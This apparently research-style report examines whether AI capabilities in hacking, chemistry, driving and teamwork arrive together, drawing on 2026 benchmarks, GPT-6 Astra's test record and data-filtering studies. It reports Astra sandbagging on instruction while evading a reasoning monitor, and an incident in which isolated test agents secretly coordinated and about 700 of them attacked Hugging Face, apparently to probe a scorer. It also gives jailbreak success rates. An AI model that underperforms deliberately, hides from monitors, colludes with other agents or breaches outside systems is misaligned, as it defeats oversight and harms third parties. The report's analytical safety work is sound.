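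The correlation is so high partly because the models' capability scores range widely, from 11.6 to 57.6. Among the six models that score above 50, the correlation is about −0.5, although six models are too few to establish a negative relationship. The three from Anthropic have the highest capability scores of the six and the lowest teamwork scores. General capability therefore separates strong teammates from weak ones, but it does not reliably predict which leading model will be the best teammate.

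The same unevenness appears in individual tasks, including two that both models could do when working alone. In the first, a supplier announced a price rise while a colleague on leave had an order waiting. Astra found the order and placed it in time, but Opus 5.5 dealt only with its own orders. In the second, Opus noticed that a colleague's surgery list had a patient with a latex allergy in the wrong place, while Astra never opened the list.

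Handling conflict seems to be an exception to the general pattern, since more capable models scored lower on it. Frontier models found the best deal for both sides in 84% of negotiations with a calm teammate but only 14% with one who pushed and threatened to leave. However, the correlation between capability and conflict scores was only −0.34, and with 17 models the 95% interval runs from about −0.7 to 0.2. The result also depends on the scoring, which gave a model no credit for accepting the teammate's offer and half credit for holding firm, even if there was no deal. Yet the deals that models accepted under pressure were worth 93% of the best possible total, compared with 90% for deals they reached by holding firm. These results are weak evidence that models become worse at coordinating as they become more capable.

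The best current models do seem to lose less performance when they work in a team. When nothing went wrong, Astra lost 2.4 points compared with working alone, frontier models lost 3.2 on average and open-weight models lost 17. But 13 of the 18 models came out in September or October 2026, so these figures compare strong and weak models more than old and new ones. CooperBench tested models of GPT-5's generation, so its results don't show whether newer models would still lose nearly half their success when two agents share a codebase.

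A model can also become a better teammate while teams become less useful. Suppose a weak model solves 30% of tasks alone and 40% in a team, while a stronger one solves 80% alone and 81% in a team. The stronger model's team solves about twice as many tasks, but working in a team adds only one percentage point instead of ten. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) make this point in the title of the journal version of their study, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. Wu and colleagues' benchmark can't test whether teams become less useful, because it splits the facts among teammates and so measures how much working in a team hurts performance but not how much it helps.

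### How much of the coordination comes from the scaffold?

Developers can build coordination into the scaffold by deciding who assigns work, who may talk to whom and when the group has finished. In Kim and colleagues' planning tests, the same nine models averaged 17% success in independent teams and 35% in hybrid teams, although a single agent did much better than either. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* found that explicit protocols roughly doubled the performance of models limited by competence.

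Giving a team of agents more structure doesn't always improve its performance. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026) tested teams of language models on defending an area against intruders. The breach rate was 32% for a team with a commander and 29% for one whose members acted independently. The team with a commander was also the most sensitive to a degraded network, while a team that decided by consensus was the least.

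Instructions can supply part of the coordination too. Khatua and colleagues used a prompt that instructed agents to divide files into separate ranges of lines. They describe the useful ways some pairs divided their work as emergent and unprompted, but dividing files by line range is poor evidence of what the models would do without that instruction. Refining the prompt brought only marginal improvements overall, which suggests that the remaining failures came from the models or the separate workspaces.

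To find out how much the model contributes, testers could run several models in each of several scaffolds. If one model's teams did best in every scaffold, after adjusting for how well each model works alone, much of their success would be due to the model. If the ranking changed with the scaffold, a team's score would be weak evidence about any single model. Wu and colleagues did part of this by keeping the tasks and teammates the same and changing only the model under test. They found an 11-point gap between Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1, although the two have almost equal general capability.

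AI agents can sometimes coordinate without a scaffold designed for it. Before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's agents found their own way to communicate during a cybersecurity test. METR attributed their participation partly to a general inclination to help their "peers".

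## One model's record across the four domains

The evidence on each domain so far comes mostly from different models, so it can't show whether one model has all four capabilities. Collecting one model's results in every domain tests this more directly. GPT-6 Astra is the best candidate because outside researchers have tested its hacking, driving and teamwork. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November 2026, after the driving and teamwork studies.

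### GPT-6 Astra's results

The table combines outside studies, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model. A blank cell means there appears to be no published result, not that Astra failed.

| Domain | Test | Result | Tester | Elicitation | Safeguards | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
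| Cyber-offence | Zero Energy network | Solved in all 11 completed runs | AISI | A goal and no hints | Cyber safeguards off | Unclear |
| Cyber-offence | FrontierCyber: flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 challenges | Irregular | Sandbox without public internet | Unclear | Unclear |
| Cyber-offence | Unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system | Working attacks on both | OpenAI | Codex, web access, up to 64 subagents | Unclear | Unclear |
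| Chemistry | Chemistry alone | | | | | |
| Biology, as a stand-in for chemistry | Virology troubleshooting | 57.8% of answered questions | SecureBio | Unclear | Filters off | Pre-release checkpoint |
| Driving | Parking-lot course | 49%, then 100% | Ramabadran and colleagues | Codex, one command at a time | Unclear | Unclear |
| Driving | Public roads | | | | | |
| Coordination | Eight aspects of teamwork | 76.5 out of 100 | Wu and colleagues | Scripted teammates | Unclear | Unclear |
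| Coordination | Two agents on one codebase | | | | | |

Astra can therefore hack, work with others and drive a little, but at very different levels. Zero Energy would challenge a professional, whereas most learner drivers could steer around a 127-metre course of cones. If every domain required professional competence, Astra would qualify in cyber-offence but not in driving, because nobody has tested its driving at that level.

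The chemistry row is blank even though OpenAI rates Astra "High" for biological and chemical capability. All ten tests behind that rating use biological tasks. OpenAI says it prioritises biological threats because they could be more severe, and it uses the results as indicators for both subjects. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes a chemistry figure for GPT-6.2 Astra, but it measures the model's safeguards rather than its ability in chemistry. Attempts to get Astra's help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time, compared with 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Models from 2024 already did well on written chemistry exams, so Astra very probably would too.

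The results may not all come from the same weights either. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested a pre-release checkpoint. For some biology tests, OpenAI also used a "helpful-only" version, which doesn't refuse dangerous requests. The ordinary version scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version 0.35 at predicting how small changes affect a protein, but on another prediction task they scored 0.42 and 0.45. Differences this small probably don't matter for the broad profile, but strictly speaking, the table describes a group of closely related models.

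Refusals make a larger difference. OpenAI asked Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, and it got 38 (63.3%) right. OpenAI also calculated an upper limit of 90% by counting refusals and evasive answers as correct, which implies about 16 such responses. SecureBio leaves out refused questions, which would give Astra 38 out of 44, or 86%. The experts' most common answers were right 80% of the time, so whether Astra beats them depends on how the tester treats refusals.

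A model might also do badly on purpose. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. Astra was following instructions in these experiments, so they don't show that it held back in any of the tests in the table.

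### What improved from one model to the next

Comparing Astra with OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gives some idea of whether the domains advance together.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber challenges solved | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Targets breached in OpenAI's Sandbox Bench | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Reverse-engineering tasks solved at the first attempt | 55.9% | 88.0% |
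| SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 66.5% | 65.9% |
| Predicting how well altered viral shells assemble (rank correlation) | 0.529 | 0.528 |
| Predicting the effects of changes to a protein (R²) | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Cyber scores rose sharply while most of these biology scores barely moved. One of the clearer improvements in biology came on a task that involves a lot of programming, in which SecureBio asked agents to rebuild biological AI models from published papers. The helpful-only version of Astra reached 83% of the published performance, against 69% for Sol. Astra may have done better on this task because of its software skills, without knowing more biology.

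GPT-6.2 Astra continued the pattern. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the model ran code of its own choosing in 53.5% of attempts against recently disclosed browser flaws, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. An earlier report put GPT-6 Astra at 39.0% on what seems to be the same set of flaws, so OpenAI may have changed the scoring or the settings. In biology, thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* notes slightly lower results on the tests for the High threshold and a small net gain on the harder ones.

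This looks more like the contingent world than the deep one, since a single underlying ability should have raised the biology scores too. But OpenAI thinks two of its four High-level biology tests may be saturated, which would hide further improvement. The biology results also vary by test. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra set a new high on a test that includes interpreting real biological data.

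### A second developer's model

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has results on comparable tests in three of the four domains.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym: building attacks from known flaws | 42.4% | 30.4% |
| Parking-lot course, best attempt | 100% | 45% |
| Teamwork | 76.5 | About 66 |
| Chemistry alone | | |

Astra leads on all three, so these results show no sign that the two models have different strengths. However, the driving result comes from one trial of each model. OpenAI, Anthropic's competitor, published the comparison that the ExploitGym scores come from, and any active safeguards would have lowered Fable's score.

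Comparing models on more kinds of work shows that their strengths differ. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested leading models on very difficult tasks in 11 domains. Claude Opus 5.5 did best at chip design, hardware design and quantitative trading. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led in biology and, narrowly, in software engineering, while GPT-6 Astra led in materials science and in research on improving AI. A general index can hide such differences. On Artificial Analysis's index, Carbon scores 60 and Astra about 57, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026).

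Kan and colleagues also found that models from one family sometimes have very similar peaks. The developer's choice of training data or the family's shared design features could produce this. The tasks are so hard that the best model scored only 12% overall, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. A model could therefore lead a domain by solving only a few more tasks than the others.

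Safeguards affect these profiles too. Kan and colleagues think Carbon's lead in biology probably reflects weaker safety filters. They also call Muse Wonder Full the best *available* cyber model by a meaningful margin, and cite it as an example of how much filters matter when users choose a model. Their ranking therefore applies to the models as offered to users, filters included, rather than to the underlying weights.

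### Gato, an early generalist

In 2022, DeepMind tested more cleanly whether different capabilities could coexist in one network, called Gato (Reed et al., *A Generalist Agent*). Gato converted text, images, game controls and robot movements into one stream of tokens and learned to predict what came next. With the same weights, it could caption images, hold a simple conversation, play Atari games and stack blocks with a real robot arm.

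DeepMind trained Gato on 604 control tasks, and it reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of them. This was strong evidence that a single network could learn many unrelated skills, though often at a modest level. In conversation, its replies were frequently superficial or wrong. The researchers kept Gato to about 1.2 billion parameters so that it could control a robot in real time, a constraint that also favours small models in cars.

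Gato could have learned each of its 604 tasks separately, because its training data included recordings of capable agents doing all of them. Its breadth therefore does not show that learning one task helped with another. The researchers tested for transfer in a smaller experiment, using four tasks left out of training. They adapted pretrained copies of the network to each task and compared them with a network that started from random weights. Pretraining helped on some tasks but not on an Atari boxing game. Learning to play many games and control a robot may therefore not help a network learn a new game.

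### Do developers find one model enough?

If a general model did everything well enough, developers would have less reason to sell specialised versions, but OpenAI has sold cyber versions of its general models. infosecge's *The AI cyber race* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave vetted security professionals wider access to GPT-5.5-Cyber in May 2026, and GPT-5.6-Cyber followed.

A specialised name may reflect wider access rather than specialised skill, though. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme relaxes some of Astra's restrictions for vetted defenders. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a proof-of-concept attack with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. Its completion rate for authorised practice attacks rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Astra already had these skills, and the programme gave more users access to them. OpenAI takes the same approach in biology, where approved organisations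 use its main models with fewer restrictions.

Tighter restrictions can make a more capable model less useful. According to Infobae, OpenAI acknowledges that the GPT-6.2 models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work, although they are better at finding and exploiting flaws. A company could therefore need a separate cyber product even if one set of weights were best at everything.

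Coding seems to have moved into the main models. In February 2026, OpenAI released a model named for coding, GPT-5.3-Codex. By November, Mynavi News reports, it offered GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for both office work in ChatGPT and software development in Codex. The two models differ mainly in size and price. On one test of changing existing code, Sol scored within half a point of Astra at about a fifth of the cost.

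These releases suggest that OpenAI finds one model good enough for office work, programming and security, with cheaper versions for easier jobs. They don't show that training on one kind of work helps with the others, because OpenAI may train the same model on all of them. There has been no similar merger with driving. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* lists text and images as the model's only inputs, so using it to drive would require sending it a series of still images.

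### Combining capabilities in one task

Having several capabilities is easier than using them together. Suppose that a hospital's freezers fail after a cyberattack. An AI agent has to regain control of the freezers, work out which chemicals have spoiled, and arrange replacements with agents at other hospitals. It succeeds at each stage 80% of the time when tested separately. If failures are independent, its chance of completing the whole job is

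0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

or about 51%. A model that looks good in all three domains would fail nearly half the time.

Failures often aren't independent. If the same weakness, such as losing track of a long task, caused all three kinds of failure, the agent would fail every stage on the same jobs and could still complete 80% of them overall. If the failures never overlapped, it would complete only 40%. The true figure is between these two, provided that combining the stages doesn't make any of them harder.

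Combining stages often makes them harder, because the model has to notice when one stage is finished, carry the right facts into the next, and recover when an early mistake shows up later. If it passed the right information between stages only 90% of the time, its overall chance of success would fall from 51% to 46%. Testers could measure this loss by giving a model each stage separately and then the whole task. If it completed the whole task much less often than its results on the separate stages predicted, that would suggest it has trouble combining its skills.

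Published tests of Astra come closest to this within cyber-offence. Help Net Security reports that the Astra models had to draw on protocol analysis, operating-system internals and cryptography on Zero Energy. OpenAI's browser test may also have combined hacking with coordination, because Astra could use up to 64 subagents. Astra took 29 hours to break into a version of the browser that lacked some protections, then another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. But OpenAI doesn't report what a single agent achieved with the same budget, so the result doesn't show whether coordination helped.

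### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents combined hacking and coordination in a real, unplanned attack. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test with about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another, but according to METR's investigation, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined an attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

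The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it three days later. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, according to its technical report. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

AI agents broke into a real organisation's systems and communicated on a large scale while doing so. One case is enough to show that this is possible. The usual objections to artificial tests apply less here because nobody had built the target as a test or told the agents to work together.

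The incident doesn't belong in Astra's record, because OpenAI says in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that Astra was not involved. The attack also didn't require driving or chemistry, so it is evidence about combining at most two of the four capabilities.

It also can't show how often agents would do this. For that, we would need to count similar tests in which agents had the same opportunity and either didn't attack or didn't succeed. After the incident, OpenAI added tests of whether Astra looks for other agents or responds to their messages when it shouldn't. These are more a measure of a model's inclination to communicate than of its skill at working in a group.

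The hardest thing to judge is how much the agents' coordination contributed. Even if all 700 had worked independently, each with a 0.5% chance of breaking in, there would have been a 97% chance that at least one succeeded. The messages may have improved those odds by letting agents build on one another's discoveries, or many agents may have repeated the same work. Researchers could find out by rerunning the attempt against a sealed copy of the target, giving two groups of agents the same total budget but only one group access to the message board.

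## Training experiments: does one capability bring or need another?

Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, cyber scores rose sharply while most biology scores barely moved. OpenAI probably changed many things between the two models, so the comparison can't show whether work on one skill affected another. To find that out, a researcher has to change the training for one skill, hold everything else fixed and measure the other skills.

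Suppose a model scores 40% on a tax test. One copy gets extra training on piano transcription and then scores 48%. Another copy gets the same amount of training on unrelated material and scores 45%. The second copy gained 5 points without any piano training, so only 3 of the first copy's 8 points can be credited to piano training itself. Neither copy saw new tax data, so training on both skills at once can't explain the difference.

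Each comparison takes at least two training runs, which is very expensive for the largest models, so most published experiments use small ones.

### Does mathematics training help with anything else?

Developers train models heavily on maths because software can easily check the answers. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether this training also improves performance on other tasks. To compare two training methods, they trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with about 14 billion parameters, on the same maths questions.

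In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked solutions word by word. Here the solutions came from a larger model, and the researchers kept only those with the right final answer. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The table shows scores in percent. The fine-tuned model in the table is the copy that learned from long, reasoned solutions.

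| Test | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
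| Conversational questions (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| Recognising made-up answers (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Both methods greatly improved competition maths, but the fine-tuned copy got worse at programming and at all four tasks that need little reasoning. The copy trained with reinforcement learning improved on every test. Maths training can therefore help or harm the same skill, depending on the method. Huan and colleagues saw a similar pattern among more than 20 existing open models, although those also differed in size, design and training data.

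They summarise the side effects with a "transferability index":

index = 100 × (average relative gain on other tests) / (average relative gain on maths tests)

For tasks that need little reasoning, the index is 29.3 with reinforcement learning and −41.2 with supervised fine-tuning. The positive figure depends heavily on one test, CoQA, where a rise from 10.0% to 28.2% counts as a relative gain of 182%. Gains on the other three tests average 8%, and without CoQA the index would be about 5. The index can also be high because a model improved little at maths, since the maths gain is in the denominator. A copy trained on shorter solutions improved little at maths but a lot at planning, which gave it an index of 741.5 for other kinds of reasoning.

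Reinforcement learning raised the average score on the four other reasoning tests, and the planning test accounts for about two thirds of that gain. Some of the improvement on the planning test may not reflect better planning. A base model has had little practice at following instructions, so it can fail a test by giving its answer in the wrong form, and almost any further training might fix this. Huan and colleagues did not train a copy of the model with reinforcement learning on unrelated material, so their results can't separate better planning from better answer formatting.

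The reason the methods differed so much is also unclear. Reinforcement learning changed the model's next-word probabilities less, and its largest changes affected connecting words such as "But" and "So". Fine-tuning changed many words unrelated to maths, which fits the idea that imitating another model's text overwrites existing skills. However, on tasks that need little reasoning, reinforcement learning and fine-tuning moved the model's internal representations by almost the same amount (36.9 and 38.2 on the researchers' measure), although the average scores were 53% and 21%.

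### Training on six kinds of reasoning

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, came closer to supplying the missing control. They used reinforcement learning to train separate copies of a model, each on 3,000 examples from one of six reasoning domains: maths, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation (mostly predicting what a program will do without running it) and questions about tables. They then tested every copy on all six domains. Because only the subject of the training differed, each copy could serve as a control for the others. They found very similar patterns in models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

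Maths, code and science scores rose even when the model was trained on another domain. Logic, simulation and table scores improved little unless the model was trained on that same domain. If the gains came only from practice at answering in the right form, logic, simulation and table scores should have risen too.

Training in other domains helped with simpler maths and programming tests, but it helped much less with the harder AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench, and barely at all with the hardest tests. The researchers also trained one copy of the 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems of mixed difficulty and another mainly on hard ones. The copy trained mainly on hard problems scored higher on AIME (21.7% compared with 15.8%) but lower on simple programming (73.1% compared with 82.3%). A developer who trains a model to excel in one field may therefore get less transfer to easy tasks in others.

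A comparison of finished models shows that a model trained to do well at competition maths can still do badly at a puzzle that looks closely related. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 32-billion-parameter model trained mainly on maths, scored 47.5% on AIME 2024, while the model that Cheng and colleagues trained on all six domains scored 34.9%. On "zebra" puzzles, in which the solver works out who lives in which house from a list of clues, Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 0.5% and the six-domain model, which had been trained on such puzzles, scored 45.2%. The test gives partial credit, so a score that close to zero may also mean that Open-Reasoner-Zero often answered in the wrong format.

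Training on a mixture of all six domains worked about as well for each domain as training on the same 3,000 examples from that domain alone, and sometimes better. This suggests that several reasoning skills can coexist in one model without much interference, whether or not they help one another.

### New ability or better use of an old one?

Cheng and colleagues suggest that maths, code and science benefited from training in other domains because the base model had already seen so much of them in pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. On this account, the later training drew out knowledge the model already had. They cite earlier experiments in which Qwen models got better at maths even when the reward was random or given for wrong answers. If such rewards can raise a maths score, a rise after training on tables is poor evidence that the tables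 themselves helped.

Repeated attempts can help show whether training gave a model a new capability or made an existing one more reliable. Suppose training raises a model's chance of solving a problem from 10% to 50% per attempt. The trained model would do far better on a single attempt, but the untrained model would have a 99.9% chance of solving the problem at least once in 64 independent attempts. It could already solve the problem, just less reliably. If its chance had been zero before training, it would still fail however many attempts it had.

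When Cheng and colleagues gave the smaller model repeated attempts at AIME, the untrained version matched the version trained on six domains at 64 attempts. On the zebra puzzles, training let models of both sizes solve problems that the untrained versions did not solve. The larger trained model stayed ahead of its untrained version on AIME at every number of attempts they tried, so training may also have given it some new ability in maths.

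A gain in reliability can still matter a great deal, as it does over the 32 steps of AISI's corporate network attack. But training on one domain may improve another mainly where pretraining has already covered both, and would then do little for a skill that the pretraining data left out. This is closer to the contingent explanation of bundling than to the deep one.

Both studies used Qwen models, and Cheng and colleagues note that the random-reward effect is much weaker in other model families. Neither study tested hacking, driving or teamwork, and they covered chemistry only through general science questions. The best evidence of transfer into driving is still Waymo's comparison, in which starting EMMA from Gemini's general training slightly improved its planned paths.

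### Where did Mythos Preview's hacking skill come from?

In the most prominent claim of transfer in a leading model, Carlini and colleagues say that Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. They work at Anthropic, so they are in a better position to know than outsiders. AISI's tests confirm that the model has the skill but do not show where it came from.

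Carlini and colleagues' claim, as worded, would still be true if the model had read a great deal of public security writing in pretraining and then, while learning to program, repaired many faults that an attacker could have used. That would be indirect training in security, even if no one set out to teach the model to attack. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, restates the claim more strongly, saying that the model lacked training on security-related tasks.

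Other evidence fits the claim without confirming it. In the model's system card, Anthropic (2026) reports a large improvement over Claude Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks. We would expect this if general progress had improved hacking too, but also if the company had worked on every skill at once. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has similar cyber scores, which could be because hacking follows from general ability or because both companies prepared their models for security work.

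Anthropic also benefits if people believe the hacking skill emerged without deliberate training, because that makes the underlying model look powerful and spares the company from explaining why it built a hacking tool. The claim could still be true, but Anthropic's interest in it is a reason to want a control.

Anthropic could test on a smaller model whether training in programming also improves hacking. It could train one copy on programming tasks with everything about security removed, train another for the same time on an unrelated subject, and give both the same hacking tests. If the programming copy scored much higher, that would be good evidence of transfer. Until someone publishes a test like this, the claim of transfer is plausible but rests on unconfirmed testimony.

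Even if the claim is true, it may not cover every part of hacking, since evasion hardly improved between Sol and Astra.

### Leaving a subject out of the training data

Data filtering is the most direct test of whether capabilities can be separated. Researchers remove text about a subject from the pretraining data, train a model from scratch on the rest, and compare it with an otherwise identical model trained on all the data. If the first model does poorly on questions about the subject but matches the second on everything else, knowledge of the subject can be separated from the other capabilities.

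In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered training data to remove text about biology that could be relevant to weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities.

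| Study | What the filter removed | Largest model | Result on the target subject | Cost elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 8.4% of pretraining documents, chosen by biology keywords | 6.9 billion parameters | Chance level when the model judged each answer separately; above chance on multiple choice | None apparent outside biology |
| Chen and colleagues | Documents that a classifier scored as harmful | "Medium" | From 33.7% to 30.8%, where chance is 25% | No significant loss; maths results were noisy |
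| Rathi and Radford | Medical words and phrases | 1.8 billion parameters | About chance on two medical exams | Slight loss in biology |

O'Brien and colleagues built their filter in two stages. The first checks each document against a list of technical terms that a language model compiled from about 24,000 biology papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, go straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier identifies which of the remaining documents are about hazardous biology. Running both stages uses less than 1% of the compute needed to train the model. The strictest version skips the classifier and drops every document with two or more of the terms, which removed 8.4% of all documents.

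Each filtered model trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one, so the amount of training can't explain the differences. The researchers found no overall loss on everyday physical reasoning, common sense, reading comprehension or academic questions outside biology. They acknowledge that filtering out so much text could have effects that these standard benchmarks don't measure.

They also had to make sure that the hazard test measured knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original multiple-choice questions, so they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version, the model never sees the options side by side, and its answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. Their higher scores on multiple choice may partly reflect an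 ability to spot plausible options.

Anthropic's result is much weaker than its headline figure of a 33% reduction suggests. The percentage counts only the part of the score above guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

Two thirds of the model's measurable knowledge therefore remained. The unfiltered model was also only 8.7 points better than guessing, so it had little hazardous knowledge to lose. Chen and colleagues could have filtered more aggressively, but the main drawback would have been weaker performance in ordinary chemistry and biology. The effects of filtering were also hard to predict. The classifier that did best on artificial test documents made the results worse when the team added it as a second check on real training data.

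### Filtering words instead of documents

Filtering training data by whole documents is imprecise. A news report about a flood may contain one paragraph on treating cholera, and the filter has to either keep that paragraph or remove the entire report. Small fragments can also affect what a model learns. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in a few of its English training documents.

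Their filter marks individual tokens. The model can either read the marked tokens but isn't trained to predict them, or it gets a blank placeholder in their place. To decide which tokens count as medical, the researchers used a tool that breaks another model's internal activity into interpretable features, such as "references to health". They labelled a sample of text this way, then trained a small classifier to label the rest.

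When Rathi and Radford compared filters that removed the same amount of medical knowledge, the models with token filtering were better at biology, a neighbouring subject, than those with document filtering. Performance outside biology and medicine did not fall. The largest filtered models still used medical words but rarely made sense, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

Filtering also became more effective as the models grew. A model trained on unfiltered data would need only about 1/7,000 of the compute to predict medical text as well as the largest token-filtered model, and about 1/30 to match the largest document-filtered model. The 1/7,000 figure seems to be an extrapolation beyond the models actually trained, although the direction of the trend is clear. Compute grows roughly with the square of model size for models trained in this way, so the smallest model in the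 study would have used about 1/900 of the compute of the largest.

A model that knows almost no medicine can still recognise a medical question. After training on examples of refusals, the models with placeholders refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. They were worse at telling one branch of medicine from another. A model can therefore learn that a subject is off limits without knowing the subject, at least when the boundary is broad.

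### Removing knowledge from a finished model

Unlearning methods try to remove a capability after training. One such method, circuit breaking, trains the model so that hazardous text produces scrambled internal activity while harmless text produces the same activity as before. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, circuit breaking lowered multiple-choice hazard scores more than filtering did, and both had similarly small effects on general ability.

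These results are weaker evidence of separability than filtering results, because a low score may mean that the knowledge is suppressed rather than removed. Both Rathi and Radford and O'Brien and colleagues conclude that current methods usually fail to remove knowledge more than superficially. A developer who discovers a dangerous capability after training may therefore have to withhold it with refusals and product filters, even if different training data could easily have prevented it.

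### Why correlated capabilities can still be separable

Filtering results need not conflict with benchmark correlations. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that models with greater general capability also tend to score higher on tests of hazardous knowledge, but this correlation doesn't show that a capable model has to be a hazardous one.

An invented example shows why that doesn't follow. Five models have general scores of 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80, and hazard scores of 35, 42, 50, 57 and 65. The correlation is almost exactly 1. All five were trained on similar web text, which contained much the same hazardous material, and the better learners learned more of it. The developer of the strongest model then retrains it without that material. Its general score is still 80, but its hazard score is now 25, the score expected from guessing. Adding this new version to the original five lowers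 the correlation to about 0.28.

Both findings are correct. The correlation predicts the next model's knowledge if its developer chooses data in the usual way, while the experiment shows what would happen if the developer chose differently. So a strong general factor across models doesn't establish that any two capabilities are inseparable within a single model.

### Facts, skills and larger models

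Factual knowledge about hazards is the best candidate for a capability that can be removed separately. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for these facts because they are precise and come from a small share of documents. They contrast them with general tendencies, such as writing abusive text, which a model can pick up from almost anywhere and which filtering has not reliably prevented. The evidence is strongest for biology. Chemistry was only part of what Anthropic removed, and Anthropic's study found the smallest effect.

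The programming skills used for attack and defense don't yet look separable. Anthropic argues that the capabilities that make a model dangerous in an attacker's hands also make it valuable for finding and fixing flaws. For example, if a program copies a user's name into a space that holds 20 characters without checking its length, both an attacker who wants to exploit the flaw and a defender who wants to fix it have to notice the missing check. Filtering every discussion of this mistake out of the training data might produce a model that makes the mistake in its own code. The relevant knowledge is also spread across ordinary programming text.

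None of the three filtering studies tried to remove hacking skill, so they did not test this argument. Some attack skills may be easier to separate from general programming skill than others. Avoiding detection, for instance, has fewer uses in everyday programming than finding faults does.

Results from the small models in these experiments may not hold for the largest ones. Rathi and Radford found that filtering worked better at each larger size, which is encouraging. But larger models also learn more from few examples, and no filter catches everything. A filter that caught 99% of a million hazardous documents would leave 10,000 in the training set. A model that reasons well might also work out some of the missing facts from the general chemistry and biology that developers want to keep, which a model of 1.8 billion or 6.9 billion parameters could hardly do.

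The tests differ too. Multiple-choice questions measure recall, but the concern with leading models is that they can troubleshoot an experiment or guide someone through a long procedure. Those skills combine facts with general reasoning, so removing the facts might weaken the skills without eliminating them.

Some developers already filter their training data. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI removed harmful material, especially knowledge about biosecurity hazards, before training an open-weight model. Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, told the magazine that leading companies have the resources for this kind of research but reveal very little about their pretraining. No company has published the most informative comparison, between two frontier models that differ only in whether their training data was filtered.

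## How scenario models treat bundling

A scenario model is a structured account of how AI and its effects could develop, written as a story or a set of equations. Its builders have to assume something about whether capabilities will arrive together, and that assumption can substantially change the forecast.

Suppose four hazardous capabilities each have a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. If they are independent, there is a 6.25% chance (0.5⁴) that all four arrive and a 93.75% chance that at least one does. If they are fully bundled, either all four arrive or none do, so both chances are 50%.

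In an intermediate case, each capability's score is the sum of two random numbers from the same bell curve centred on zero. All four capabilities share the first number, and each has its own second number. A capability arrives if its score is above zero. The shared number accounts for half of each score's variance, so any two scores correlate at 0.5.

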